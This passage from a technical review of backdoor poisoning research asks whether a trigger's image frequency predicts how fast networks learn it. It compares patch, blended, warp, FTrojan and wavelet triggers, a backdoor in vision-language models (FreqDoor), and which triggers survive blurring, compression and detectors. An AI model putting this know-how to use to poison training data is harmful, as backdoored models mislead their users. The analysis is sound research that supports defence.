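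Zhao and colleagues cite the 2024 finding about low-frequency backdoors as the reason to expect a separation. Their success shows that gradients can be used to detect poisoned text, but it doesn't test that finding. Their work also isn't an independent replication, because Gongshen Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University is an author of all four papers, from MuScleLoRA to ProtegoFed.

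## Are patch, blended and smooth triggers learned in the order of their image frequencies?

Anyone can compute a trigger's image frequencies from its pixels, and several groups have published how readily networks learn particular triggers. If networks learned low image frequencies first, they would learn smooth triggers before patches and noisy blended triggers. The spectra and learning speeds mostly come from different studies, which used different networks, poison rates and versions of each trigger, so only large or repeated differences are reliable.

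### Which triggers add high image frequencies

Zeng and colleagues averaged the cosine transforms of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and of 1,000 photographs from PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces. They cite the finding that the average spectrum of natural images falls off roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the image frequency. In vision research this law usually describes power, the square of a wave's amplitude, so the amplitude falls as $1/f$. All eight kinds of trigger they examined added strong high-frequency components to this spectrum, though for different reasons.

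A small patch adds high frequencies to an image because slow waves alone can't add up to something that is bright in one place and zero everywhere else. The transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so the patch adds its own spectrum to that of the picture. For example, a row of four pixels with one white pixel, $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, has the coefficients $D = (0.50,\ 0.65,\ 0.50,\ 0.27)$, whereas only the first coefficient of a constant row is nonzero.

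A white square of 3 by 3 pixels away from the border has about 85% of its power at frequencies below half the maximum in both directions, so a patch like this is not mainly a high-frequency pattern. Its high frequencies stand out because photographs have so little power at those frequencies.

For blended triggers, Zeng and colleagues argue that mixing two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels vary more. This needs a qualification. Let $V$ be the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels in the original pictures and $V'$ the same quantity in the blended-in picture. If the two are unrelated, the mixture $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha t$ has an average squared difference of

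$$(1-\alpha)^2V + \alpha^2V'.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, this is $0.64V + 0.04V'$, which exceeds $V$ only if $V'$ is more than nine times $V$. Mixing in another ordinary photograph would therefore make neighbouring pixels vary less. The traces that Zeng and colleagues saw probably come partly from the trigger, a Hello Kitty cartoon with hard outlines. The argument works better for a watermark, because the attacker adds it at full strength without fading the original.

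Some triggers consist of fine detail from the start. One attack searches for the smallest change (by norm) that fools a network, and the result looks like fine noise. Another uses an image generator to give a face an artificial feature such as a smile. These generators repeatedly enlarge a small image, which leaves high-frequency traces.

The traces are strong enough to identify poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues trained a detector on the cosine transforms of clean images and of images they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends. The training data included none of the actual triggers, but the detector flagged 98.5% of triggered images on average over three datasets. A detector trained on pixels flagged only 1.38% of the CIFAR-10 images with a white square and 30.90% of those with the blended cartoon. The published accuracies imply that the frequency detector also flagged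 about 12% of clean images in GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs.

The white square was the hardest of the seven CIFAR-10 triggers for the frequency detector, which detected 90.50% of the images carrying it. Detection shows that a trigger leaves a trace in an image's frequencies, but not that a backdoored classifier relies on that trace.

### Which triggers networks fit first

The most useful set of learning curves is in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, where Li and colleagues plotted the training loss for nine attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison rate. Six had a loss near zero after two epochs:

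- the grid patch
- the Trojan watermark
- the blended random pixels
- the grid with adversarial noise (CL)
- an attack called Dynamic, which generates a different trigger for each image
- DFST, which changes a picture's style

The three slower attacks were the sinusoidal stripes (SIG) and two attacks, FC and LBA, that work by manipulating a network's internal features.

The networks learned these patterns in nearly the reverse of the order that image frequency would suggest. They fitted random pixels within two epochs, even though random pixels have about equal power at every frequency. They took longer to fit the stripes, which consist of a single wave of fairly low frequency.

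The curves can't be used to rank the six fast triggers, however, because all six reach the floor almost at once. Lower poison rates don't separate them well either. Li and colleagues tested six attacks at low rates, and four still had an ASR near 100% with 0.5% of the images poisoned. Two of them, the watermark and Dynamic, could succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, propose a finer measure of speed. They multiply the loss on poisoned training examples by a weight $\beta$, so that $\beta = 0$ gives a clean classifier and $\beta = 1$ a fully poisoned one. If $L$ is the trained classifier's loss on triggered test images, their learning slope is

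$$\theta = -\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta}\bigg|_{\beta=0}\right).$$

A value near 1 means that even a little weight on the poison installs the backdoor, and a value near 0 means that this weight has almost no effect. In the experiments, the poison rate, the size and visibility of the patch, and the complexity of the classifier all affected how fast the classifier learned the backdoor.

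Widening a white square patch from 3 to 8 pixels makes its norm about 2.7 times as large and also moves its spectrum towards lower frequencies. An experiment that varies only the patch size therefore can't show which change made the trigger easier to learn.

Cinà and colleagues also concluded that learning a backdoor requires a classifier's decision function to become considerably more complex, and that strong regularisation, which penalises complexity, prevents this. This seems to conflict with the idea that a backdoor is an especially simple function. Both claims can be true if the trigger rule is simple by itself but adds complexity to a function that already separates the clean classes.

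Recent measurements at a low poison rate separate the triggers better. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, tested several attacks on a ResNet18 and reported each trigger's norm. WaNet is an attack that bends the picture slightly, and BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The poison rate in this table is always 0.3%:

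| Trigger | Norm, CIFAR-100 | ASR, CIFAR-100 | Norm, Tiny-ImageNet | ASR, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2.91 | 99.8% | 4.99 | 94.04% |
| Blended | 4.98 | 88.6% | 9.95 | 84.22% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 1.64 | 91.7% | 4.94 | 87.94% |
| Colour reduction (BppAttack) | 0.52 | 88.0% | 1.04 | 4.72% |

The faintest trigger has the lowest ASR on both datasets, but among the other three, the norm predicts ASR poorly. The blended trigger has by far the largest norm, yet its ASR is lower than that of the patch and the warp. On Tiny-ImageNet, the patch's ASR is about six points higher than the warp's, although their norms are almost the same.

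Even the order of the patch and blended triggers isn't settled. In the poisoning-selection experiments on Tiny-ImageNet described earlier, the blended trigger did far better than the patch at low poison rates, but Tajalli and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset. Data augmentation may be one reason. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues suspected that it slows the learning of the patch. It does less harm to a pattern that covers the whole image, so differences in augmentation and patch size could easily reverse the order.

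### Sinusoidal stripes

The stripes in Li and colleagues' slow group come from Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*. The attack adds to the pixel in column $j$ of a picture with $m$ columns the value

$$v_j = \Delta \sin\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the height of the wave and $f$ the number of cycles across the picture. For traffic signs they used $\Delta = 20$, on a scale from 0 to 255, and $f = 6$. A picture 32 pixels wide can hold at most 16 cycles, so the wave is at a bit over a third of the maximum horizontal frequency, and it doesn't vary vertically at all.

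With pixel values from 0 to 1, these stripes have a norm of about 3.1 on a 32 by 32 colour image, close to the 2.84 that Tajalli and colleagues measured for a patch on CIFAR-10. If Li and colleagues used the same settings for the stripes, their slow trigger had about the same norm as a typical patch but a much simpler spectrum.

Low image frequency may not be why the stripes are learned slowly, because the stripe attack is also a clean-label attack. The attacker adds stripes only to airplanes, so a network can fit those images by learning what airplanes look like. In the patch attack, the attacker puts a patch on a frog and labels it airplane, so the patch is the only feature that predicts the label.

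CL also leaves the labels unchanged, and its loss was near zero after two epochs. But CL adds adversarial noise, which makes the ordinary features of the target class harder to use and leaves the patch as the easier cue. We therefore can't tell from comparing CL with SIG whether the unchanged labels or the stripes caused SIG's delay.

It is also unclear how many striped images the network saw. Taken literally, a 10% poison rate means 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The training set has only 5,000 airplanes, so all of them would have stripes. If Li and colleagues meant 10% of the target class, the network saw only 500 striped images, and this alone could explain the slower fit.

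On MNIST, Barni and colleagues used a ramp, a gradual brightening from one side of the image to the other, with $\Delta = 40$. They considered the ramp, which has an even lower image frequency than the stripes, unsuitable for traffic signs. A likely reason is that lighting causes many gradual changes in brightness in outdoor photographs, whereas MNIST digits have a plain black background. These changes would hide the ramp in traffic-sign images, as the calculation for a uniform brightening predicts.

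Stripes would be a good way to test the effect of image frequency, because varying $f$ changes the wave's frequency but leaves its norm almost unchanged. One could put the stripes on images from every class, relabel those images, and train one network for each value of $f$.

### Warped and input-specific triggers

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, introduced the warping attack, which moves each pixel a short distance according to a fixed, smooth field. Because the field is smooth, one might expect a low-frequency trigger. But the change in pixel values also depends on the picture. If $m(u)$ is the displacement at position $u$, the change there is approximately

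$$x(u + m(u)) - x(u) \approx \nabla x(u)\cdot m(u),$$

where $\nabla x$ is the slope of the picture's brightness. A flat sky hardly changes, while the edge of a wing changes a lot. A wave's slope is proportional to its frequency, which cancels the $1/f$ fall in the amplitudes of a natural image. By this estimate, a warp changes a photograph about as much at high image frequencies as at low ones.

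The same field therefore produces a different pixel change in every picture. ISSBA, the hidden-text attack, is also input-specific. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) tested how much this variation weakens the attack. To make a fixed version of ISSBA, it subtracted a clean image from its poisoned copy and added the difference to every other image as the trigger. It made three such versions, each from a different image, and also compared WaNet with a fixed version.

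On a subset of ImageNet with a ResNet-18, every fixed version of ISSBA had a higher ASR than the input-specific attack at every poison rate. This is one of the cleaner comparisons available because each fixed pattern is one that the input-specific attack produces, so its spectrum and norm should be typical of the attack. The main difference is whether the pattern stays the same from image to image. Networks learned the constant pattern more easily, as the ramp argument predicts for triggers that move all images in one direction.

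*SoK* (2023), a comparison of trigger properties, found the same order between attacks. Its experiments used transfer learning, which adapts networks already trained on other images. At the highest poison rate tested, the patch reached an ASR of 99%, ISSBA 90% and WaNet 59%. ISSBA and WaNet, the two input-specific attacks, failed when few images were poisoned.

These triggers can still succeed in other settings. Nguyen and Tran trained eight networks on CIFAR-10, each with a different warping field, using a training procedure designed for the attack. The ASR averaged 99.40%. Tajalli and colleagues measured an ASR of 98.5% for WaNet on the same dataset at a 5% poison rate.

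Dynamic is a clearer exception. It makes a new trigger for each image, yet it is in Li and colleagues' fast group, and at a 1% poison rate its ASR of 99.87% was the highest of the six attacks they tested. They used a generator that its designers had already trained to produce effective triggers. Such a generator may well learn to give all its triggers a common feature. The triggers would then vary much less in the features that a network learns than in their pixels.

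### The optimised smooth trigger

Zeng and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that smooth triggers are easy to learn. At a 10% poison rate on CIFAR-10, the network learned their smooth trigger before it learned much else. The ASR reached about 95% within the first epoch, while training accuracy was still below 30%. If that accuracy includes the poisoned images, they account for about 9.5 percentage points of it, so the network classified fewer than about 23% of the clean images correctly. On GTSRB, the ASR passed 90% within one epoch and finished at 97.86%.

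They also tried the obvious way to make a smooth trigger, running random patches and nature pictures through a low-pass filter. Five such triggers had an average final ASR of 75.54%, compared with 97.25% for the optimised one, and the networks needed more epochs to converge. Average clean accuracy fell by about nine points, to 76.29%.

All six triggers were smooth, but only one was easy to learn. That trigger had at least two other advantages. Zeng and colleagues optimised it against a classifier already trained on clean images, so it points in a direction that such a network already uses to recognise the target class. The network they then poisoned also had the same design as that classifier.

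Zeng and colleagues also didn't fix the target label in advance. At each round they chose the label that most of the altered images had drifted towards, so the attack targeted the class that was easiest to reach. A network trained only on clean images would probably assign many of the triggered images to this class too. They don't report how many, so we can't tell how much of the 95% came from the poison.

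The filtered triggers may have been at a disadvantage because a low-pass filter removes part of a pattern and so reduces its norm. Zeng and colleagues don't give the norms. Clean accuracy was also low with these triggers, possibly because a smooth pattern can resemble the ordinary variation between photographs, so that the network sometimes mistakes a clean picture for a triggered one. The optimised trigger reduced clean accuracy by only one point.

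An experiment could isolate the effect of smoothness by optimising several triggers against the same classifier, with the same target label and norm but different filters. Without such an experiment, the result shows that a trigger can lack conspicuous high-frequency traces and still be learned very fast, but not that smoothness is the reason.

The smooth trigger still left some traces. Before Zeng and colleagues retrained their frequency detector to recognise it, the detector flagged 55.31% of the GTSRB images that carried the trigger, compared with roughly 12% of clean images.

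### Keeping only part of a trigger's spectrum

Comparisons between different triggers always confound image frequency with other properties. *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain* (Rao, Wang and Liu, 2024) took a more direct approach by dividing up the spectra of four existing triggers: a patch, the Dynamic attack, WaNet and ISSBA.

Their low band contains waves whose horizontal and vertical frequencies are both below a chosen cut-off, and their high band contains waves whose frequencies are both above it. A wave with a high horizontal frequency and a low vertical frequency belongs to neither band, so Barni's stripes would fall outside the high band at any value of $f$.

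One experiment trained networks on images filtered to keep only the low or only the high frequencies, with the cut-off at a third of the spectrum. Networks trained on the high band could memorise clean images but did poorly on new ones, yet they quickly learned the poisoned images and recognised the trigger in new images. Networks trained on the low band learned the clean task and the patch trigger but had trouble with the warp trigger.

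Another experiment left the clean picture whole and kept only one frequency band of the trigger's change. Either band of the patch was enough to install a backdoor. For WaNet, the middle and high frequencies worked but the low ones didn't. Including more of the higher frequencies made the network fit the trigger faster. This agrees with the estimate that a warp changes high frequencies as much as low ones, because low-frequency changes of that size are small compared with the natural variation between pictures.

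In another test, they kept only the patch's frequencies in the top half of the range, both horizontally and vertically. For a white square of 3 by 3 pixels, this leaves only about 5% to 7% of the original norm and makes the trigger almost invisible. The ASR fell from 99.99% to 99.82% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 97.17% to 99.16% on Tiny-ImageNet. At a 10% poison rate, the patch's high frequencies are evidently enough for the attack to succeed.

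In their most informative experiment, they added fixed random noise to the cosine coefficients of one band as the trigger and varied its strength. A strength of 0.06 gave a high ASR in the high band, while even a strength of 0.8 gave a lower ASR in the low band.

Triggers of equal strength have different norms here, because the high band has more coefficients. If the cut-off was again at a third, a 32 by 32 picture has 441 coefficients in the high band and 121 in the low band, and the low band needed about seven times as much trigger norm as the high band.

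Rao and colleagues argue that this happens because ordinary labels depend mainly on an image's low frequencies, so a low-frequency trigger has to compete with information the network already needs. They connect this with the frequency principle, but they misread the principle as a claim about image frequencies.

The spread of clean images offers a simpler explanation. Suppose each cosine coefficient varies independently across clean pictures with standard deviation $\sigma_k$, and the trigger changes coefficient $k$ by $t_k$. The best linear detector then separates triggered from clean pictures by

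$$\sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{t_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2}$$

standard deviations. If $\sigma_k$ falls as $1/f$, low-band noise needs about 3.7 times the norm of high-band noise for the same separation. If $\sigma_k$ falls as $1/f^2$, it needs about 12 times the norm. The measured factor of seven lies between them. This is a rough estimate that rests on an assumed cut-off, but it shows that the gap is about as large as the statistics of photographs would lead one to expect.

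Rao and colleagues then built an attack from this result. To poison each picture, they take the low-frequency coefficients of a random picture from the target class, rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, and add them to the high frequencies of the original picture. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was at least 99.9% in every setting with a strength of 0.2 or more.

The rescaled numbers are never negative, so this trigger pushes the high-frequency coefficients of every poisoned image upwards. A network can learn that shared direction as if it were a fixed trigger, even though the trigger has different sources and varies between images, which should make it harder to learn.

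### Spectra and speeds side by side

The table below collects the results for CIFAR-10, except for ISSBA. Tajalli and colleagues measured the norms, apart from the value for the stripes, which is calculated. Studies use somewhat different versions of a trigger, so the spectrum, norm and speed in a row don't always describe exactly the same pattern.

| Trigger | Image spectrum | Norm | How readily networks learn it |
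|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Mostly low, with a strong high-frequency tail | 2.84 | Loss near zero in two epochs; ASR 100% at 0.3% poison |
| Blended random pixels | About equal at all frequencies | Not reported | Loss near zero in two epochs; ASR 99.48% at 1% poison |
| Blended trigger | High-frequency traces | 4.92 | ASR 94.8% at 0.3% poison |
| Optimised smooth trigger | Mainly low | Not reported | ASR about 95% in one epoch at 10% poison |
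| Filtered patches and pictures | Low | Not reported | More epochs; average final ASR 75.54% at 10% poison |
| Sinusoidal stripes, labels unchanged | One fairly low frequency | About 3.1 | More than two epochs; ASR 62.13% at 1% poison |
| Warp (WaNet) | Spread out; works through middle and high frequencies | 1.42 | ASR 95.3% at 2% poison |
| Colour reduction (BppAttack) | Not measured; probably fine-grained | 0.525 | ASR 69.5% at 2% poison |
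| Hidden text (ISSBA) | Works mainly through middle and high frequencies | Not reported | Lower ASR than its own fixed versions at every poison rate |

The triggers in these rows aren't learned in order of image frequency. The smooth triggers include one of the fastest and some of the slowest. Triggers with plenty of high-frequency content also range from fast, like random pixels, to slow, like BppAttack.

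Trigger norm predicts the order a little better. The two faintest triggers do need more poison than the patch, but norm also places the blended trigger ahead of the patch, which is wrong in these measurements. Keeping the trigger the same in every image helps learning in the one comparison that changes little else. The noise experiment suggests that image frequency matters indirectly, because a trigger of a given norm is easier to distinguish at high frequencies, where clean photographs vary least.

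## Do high-frequency triggers contradict the preference for simple features?

Several attacks use triggers made only of fine detail, and networks learn them well. This seems to contradict spectral bias. The argument for a contradiction has four premises:

- Networks trained by gradient descent learn simple features before complicated ones.
- Simple features are low-frequency features.
- A trigger made of fine detail is a high-frequency feature.
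- Networks learn such triggers easily.

High-frequency triggers do not by themselves contradict the preference for simple features, because "frequency" has a different meaning in each case. Networks prefer functions with a low response frequency, while these triggers have a high image frequency, meaning they are made of fine detail. A trigger made of fine detail need not have a high response frequency, and spectral bias gives no reason to call low image frequencies simple. Spectral bias therefore doesn't imply that networks should learn these triggers late or badly just because they contain fine detail.

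*Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021, not the team behind the statistical theory of poisoning) introduced a clear example, the FTrojan attack. The cosine transform expresses a 32 by 32 picture as a sum of waves with indices from (0, 0), which is constant, to (31, 31), which is almost a checkerboard. One FTrojan trigger adds a fixed number to the amount of wave (31, 31) in the picture's colour channels. That amount is a weighted sum of pixel values, so a linear detector is enough, as with the checkerboard score.

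Wang and colleagues cite two of the original papers on the frequency principle as evidence that convolutional networks can learn features in an image's frequency domain. Those papers concern response frequency, so they are not evidence about whether networks can learn a trigger at high image frequencies.

### Triggers from different parts of the spectrum

Two later attacks use other parts of the spectrum. In *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for triggers made of three waves from the lowest 18.3% of the spectrum. In *WPDA*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) used wavelets, short waves that capture both how fast a pattern changes and where it is in the image. They divided each CIFAR-10 image into 16 frequency regions and placed the trigger in four, spread across the spectrum but excluding the lowest.

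Papers on faint triggers often give the size of the change as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. For a picture with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, the trigger norm is

$$\|\eta\| = \sqrt{n}\cdot 10^{-\text{PSNR}/20},$$

so a difference of 20 decibels is a factor of ten in norm. The norms in this table are calculated from the published PSNRs, and all the results are for CIFAR-10:

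| Trigger | Image frequencies | Norm | Poison rate | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan, middle | One wave, (15, 15) | 0.37 | 5% | 99.90% | 86.90% |
| FTrojan, high | One wave, (31, 31) | 0.37 | 5% | 99.90% | 86.90% |
| Low-frequency search | Three waves in the lowest 18.3% | 0.34 | 5% | 99.88% | 92.91% |
| Wavelet trigger | Four regions, lowest excluded | Given only as an intensity setting | 0.004% | 98.12% | 94.03% |

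FTrojan and the low-frequency attack lowered clean accuracy by only about 0.2 points. Networks can evidently learn even very faint triggers from any part of the spectrum. But the attack success rates are all too close to 100% to rank the triggers.

The FTrojan results show that trigger norm alone is a poor predictor of ASR. A white square of 4 by 4 pixels had a norm of about 3.6 and an ASR of 94.80%, while FTrojan's default trigger, which combines middle- and high-frequency waves, had a norm of about 0.5 and an ASR of 99.97%. If fainter triggers are harder to learn, the white square should have had the higher ASR, unless the norm is measured relative to the spread of the clean data, which is small at high image frequencies.

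The wavelet result is the most striking because the attack poisoned only two images out of 50,000, a rate of 0.004%. At that rate, a patch reached an ASR of 0.67% and a blended trigger 4.81%. But the wavelet attack had advantages besides its frequencies. Song and colleagues removed the original content from the chosen regions of the training images, so nothing there competed with the trigger. They also raised the trigger's intensity from 6 in training to 8 at test time. Hayase and Oh's formula predicts that a stronger test trigger raises the ASR, whatever its frequency.

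The wavelet trigger is also simple in form. Within each chosen region, it is a single repeated value, the average of the trigger image over that region. A linear detector can sum the wavelet coefficients in the region. In an ordinary photograph, positive and negative coefficients should largely cancel, so even a faint constant shift would stand out in the sum. This explanation is an inference, but it would account for the high ASR without any preference for particular image frequencies.

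### Comparing frequencies at equal norm

To find out whether image frequency itself matters, an experiment has to change the frequency and keep the norm fixed. FTrojan's ablation comes close. Wang and colleagues moved the trigger from one wave to another but always used the same magnitude. Each cosine wave of a given magnitude contributes equally to the norm, apart from waves with an index of zero, which they didn't test. Rounding and clipping of pixel values are the only likely sources of small differences. The poison rate was again 5%:

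| Wave | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ASR, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | 84.16% | 84.12% | 81.49% |
| (4, 4) | 70.85% | 84.59% | 44.71% |
| (8, 8) | 13.72% | 82.79% | 77.11% |
| (8, 20) | 96.91% | 85.49% | 94.63% |
| (12, 12) | 90.36% | 86.44% | 96.65% |
| (12, 16) | 99.36% | 86.95% | 91.75% |
| (20, 20) | 99.71% | 85.95% | 95.21% |
| (24, 24) | 99.58% | 86.76% | 94.27% |
| (28, 28) | 99.94% | 86.95% | 98.73% |

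On both datasets, the three slowest waves have the lowest ASRs. They also reduce clean accuracy the most on CIFAR-10, where the unpoisoned network scored 87.12%. We would expect both effects if slow waves are hard to tell apart from ordinary variation between pictures.

The Gaussian formula for an ideal classifier gives a rough check on this explanation. At a poison rate of 5%, the predicted ASR is $\Phi(r/2 - 2.94/r)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the trigger norm to the clean spread. The measured 70.85% at wave (4, 4) corresponds to $r \approx 3.0$. If the clean spread falls as $1/f$, then $r$ is about 3.4 at wave (2, 6), and the predicted ASR is 80%, close to the measured 84.16%. Under the same assumption, $r$ is about 6.1 at wave (8, 8) and the predicted ASR is over 99%, but the attack failed almost completely.

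A single bad training run might explain the poor result, since the published table gives one number per wave and no measure of variation across runs. The same wave did much better on GTSRB. A convolutional network may also learn some waves more easily than others for reasons the formula doesn't include. The clean spread therefore explains the broad division between slow and fast waves, but not every row of the table.

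In FTrojan's clean-label version, the middle and high waves were also nearly equal in size, both with a PSNR of 37.8 decibels, but the ASR was 53.33% for the middle wave and 94.89% for the high one. The difference did not appear in the ordinary attack, where both waves reached 99.90%.

Rao and colleagues' noise experiment also favoured high image frequencies, although they matched the strength of each wave rather than the total norm. None of these results fit the idea that networks learn low image frequencies more easily.

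A low-frequency trigger can still succeed at this norm. Qiao and colleagues achieved an ASR of 99.88% with a slightly smaller norm than the one in FTrojan's ablation. They chose their waves by repeated trials against a partly trained classifier, while the ablation used hand-picked waves. They also trained a different network for 200 epochs.

The two studies may not disagree, because they draw the line between low and middle frequencies in different places. If the lowest 18.3% of the spectrum is a square in the corner of the cosine transform, it extends to an index of about 13 in each direction. That square would include wave (12, 12), which Wang and colleagues call middle-frequency and which had an ASR of 90.36%.

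### Blurring and compression

Low-frequency triggers have a practical advantage that is easy to mistake for learnability. They survive blurring and JPEG compression, which remove fine detail.

A common Gaussian filter of 3 by 3 pixels averages each pixel with its neighbours, using weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in each direction. It multiplies the wave $(k, k)$ in a 32 by 32 picture by

$$\cos^4\left(\frac{\pi k}{64}\right).$$

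This leaves 93% of wave (4, 4), 30% of wave (15, 15) and 0.1% of wave (28, 28), so a trigger made of the highest-frequency waves almost disappears.

Qiao and colleagues tested the effect by running their search twice, once within the low frequencies and once over the whole spectrum, with the same attack settings. After training the networks, they blurred or compressed the triggered test images from CIFAR-10. The table gives the ASRs:

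| Treatment of test images | Low-frequency trigger | Full-spectrum trigger | FTrojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.88% | 99.73% | 99.82% |
| Gaussian filter, 3 by 3 | 98.52% | 7.81% | 6.47% |
| JPEG, quality 90% | 89.75% | 9.54% | 9.36% |
| JPEG, quality 50% | 75.93% | 8.54% | 8.58% |

The three triggers work equally well without blurring or compression. Large differences appear only after these treatments, and they can't come from learning because the networks had already finished training. Low-frequency triggers may therefore look stronger in practice simply because more of the trigger reaches the network.

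About 82% of the waves lie outside the low-frequency region, so a search that tries waves at random will mostly try those. This may be why the full-spectrum search ended with a trigger that blurring destroys, so the result doesn't show that the best triggers are at high image frequencies.

It also matters whether the images are filtered before or after training. When Wang and colleagues filtered the training images with a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter, FTrojan's ASR on CIFAR-10 fell to 26.38%. The network learned less about the trigger, but only because the filter had already removed most of it. The filter also reduced clean accuracy from 87.12% to 69.72%, so the fine detail it removes is useful for the ordinary task too.

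Low-frequency triggers are easier to install when the training pipeline compresses or blurs its images. This advantage comes from the pipeline, so although it matters to an attacker, it is not evidence that gradient descent prefers low image frequencies.

### Triggers matched to the model

Work on time series suggests that no frequency band is best for every model. In a time series, such as the readings of a motion sensor, frequency means how fast the values change over time. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added small waves to the inputs of trained classifiers, one frequency at a time, and measured how much each wave raised the loss. Recurrent networks, which process a series step by step, were more sensitive to low frequencies, while convolutional and self-attention networks were more sensitive to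 middle and high ones.

Their attack, FreqBack, shapes its triggers to follow these sensitivities, so the frequency band differs from model to model. It penalises large triggers but doesn't fix their norm. Its training objective pairs each clean series with a triggered copy, a much higher poisoning rate than in the image attacks. With a single target label, ASR averaged over five kinds of model ranged from 97.1% to 99.8% across the five datasets in the main results. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.7 points.

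The result most relevant to learnability is how much ASR drops between training and test data. On Epilepsy, a set of motion recordings, triggers from a standard adversarial method had an ASR of 98.3% on the training series but only 79.6% on new ones. FreqBack's ASR fell from 97.4% to 94.2%. Both methods optimise the trigger for each series, so optimisation alone doesn't explain why FreqBack's ASR fell less.

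Huang and colleagues conclude that networks generalise better from triggers at the frequencies they are already sensitive to. This is plausible, but FreqBack also keeps adjusting its triggers as the backdoored model trains, which could help by itself. A trained classifier's sensitivity also depends on the data as well as the architecture. For example, if a dataset's classes differ mainly in their slow movements, a classifier has to be sensitive to them.

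### FreqDoor's preference for low frequencies

A recent result seems to contradict FTrojan's. In *FreqDoor*, Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026) attacked three vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and write a reply. When the trigger is present, the backdoored model inserts the attacker's text into an otherwise normal caption or answer. To add the trigger, they mixed part of another image's frequency content into the input image. They trained the models on data that was 40% poisoned.

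With the full trigger, the ASR for captions on Flickr8k, a collection of captioned photographs, was between 98.4% and 99.8%. Prodhan and colleagues then restricted the trigger to one frequency band at a time:

| Band | PSNR | ASR, InstructBLIP | ASR, LLaVA | ASR, BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29.23 dB | 50.4% | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| Middle | 45.60 dB | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| High | 47.68 dB | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

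Prodhan and colleagues conclude that the learned backdoor is sensitive mainly to low frequencies. They kept the trained model fixed and changed only the trigger in the test images, so their experiment measures which part of a familiar trigger activates an existing backdoor. It doesn't compare how easily a model learns triggers in different frequency bands, which would require training a separate model for each band. The result therefore doesn't contradict FTrojan's ablation, although the two seem opposite.

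The triggers also differ greatly in size. The PSNR of the low-band trigger is 18.5 decibels below that of the high-band trigger, so its root-mean-square change is about 8.4 times as large, and about 6.6 times as large as the middle-band trigger's. In each band, the attack moves the picture's wave amplitudes a fixed share of the way towards those of the other picture. Photographs have most of their amplitude at low frequencies, so the same share produces a much larger change there.

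Another experiment on the same models shows how much the size of the change to the image matters. When Prodhan and colleagues reduced the other picture's share from 15% to 5%, the PSNR rose from 27.75 to 32.96 decibels, and InstructBLIP's ASR fell from 84.4% to 31.6%. Making the change about 1.8 times smaller thus cut the ASR by more than half. The middle-band and high-band triggers were more than four times fainter still, so they would probably fail even if the model had no preference among frequencies.

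A simple detector makes the same point. Suppose that a model has learned the linear score $r(x) = \eta\cdot x/\|\eta\|^2$, which rises by 1 when the full trigger $\eta$ is present. Different frequency bands are perpendicular to each other, so the part of the trigger in band $B$, written $\eta_B$, raises the score by

$$\frac{\eta\cdot\eta_B}{\|\eta\|^2} = \frac{\|\eta_B\|^2}{\|\eta\|^2}.$$

The published PSNRs imply that the low band holds about 96% of the three bands' combined power, the middle band 2% and the high band 1%. A detector that merely matched the trigger would respond to the bands in those proportions. This is only a rough guide to FreqDoor, because its pixel changes differ from picture to picture, but it shows that a strong response to the low band can come from the trigger's own spectrum.

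The blurring results are another reason for caution. A Gaussian blur reduced LLaVA's ASR on Flickr8k from 98.4% to 8.5%, compared with a fall from 99.8% to 75.9% for InstructBLIP. If LLaVA's backdoor depended only on low frequencies, blurring should have had little effect. Fine detail may be necessary for the backdoor even though it isn't sufficient, or the blur may disturb the model in some other way. Testing each band alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

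Of the attacks discussed here, FTrojan is therefore still the closest comparison of learning at equal norm. A better experiment would train several networks per frequency band, with equal trigger norms and low poison rates, and record how many steps each network takes to pass a fixed attack success rate.

### Unlearnable data

Research on making images useless as training data also tests the preference for simple features, but without a backdoor. Before publishing a set of photographs, the owner adds a faint, class-dependent change to each one. A network trained on them learns to recognise these changes instead of the pictures' contents, so it does badly on ordinary photographs, which lack the changes. Researchers call such data unlearnable and the method an availability attack.

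The name "unlearnable examples" is misleading, because networks easily fit the altered training data. Surprisingly, they learn the added changes, even though these are too faint for people to notice and typically look like noise. If image frequency determined which features are simple for a network, networks should learn the large shapes in the photographs instead.

Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found out what several such attacks have in common. The added changes are almost linearly separable by class. Write $\delta_i$ for the change added to image $i$ and $y_i$ for its label. Linear separability means that there is a list of weights $w_c$ for each class $c$ such that

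$$w_{y_i}\cdot\delta_i > w_c\cdot\delta_i \quad \text{for every other class } c$$

and every image $i$. A linear classifier that received only the added changes could then name every label correctly.

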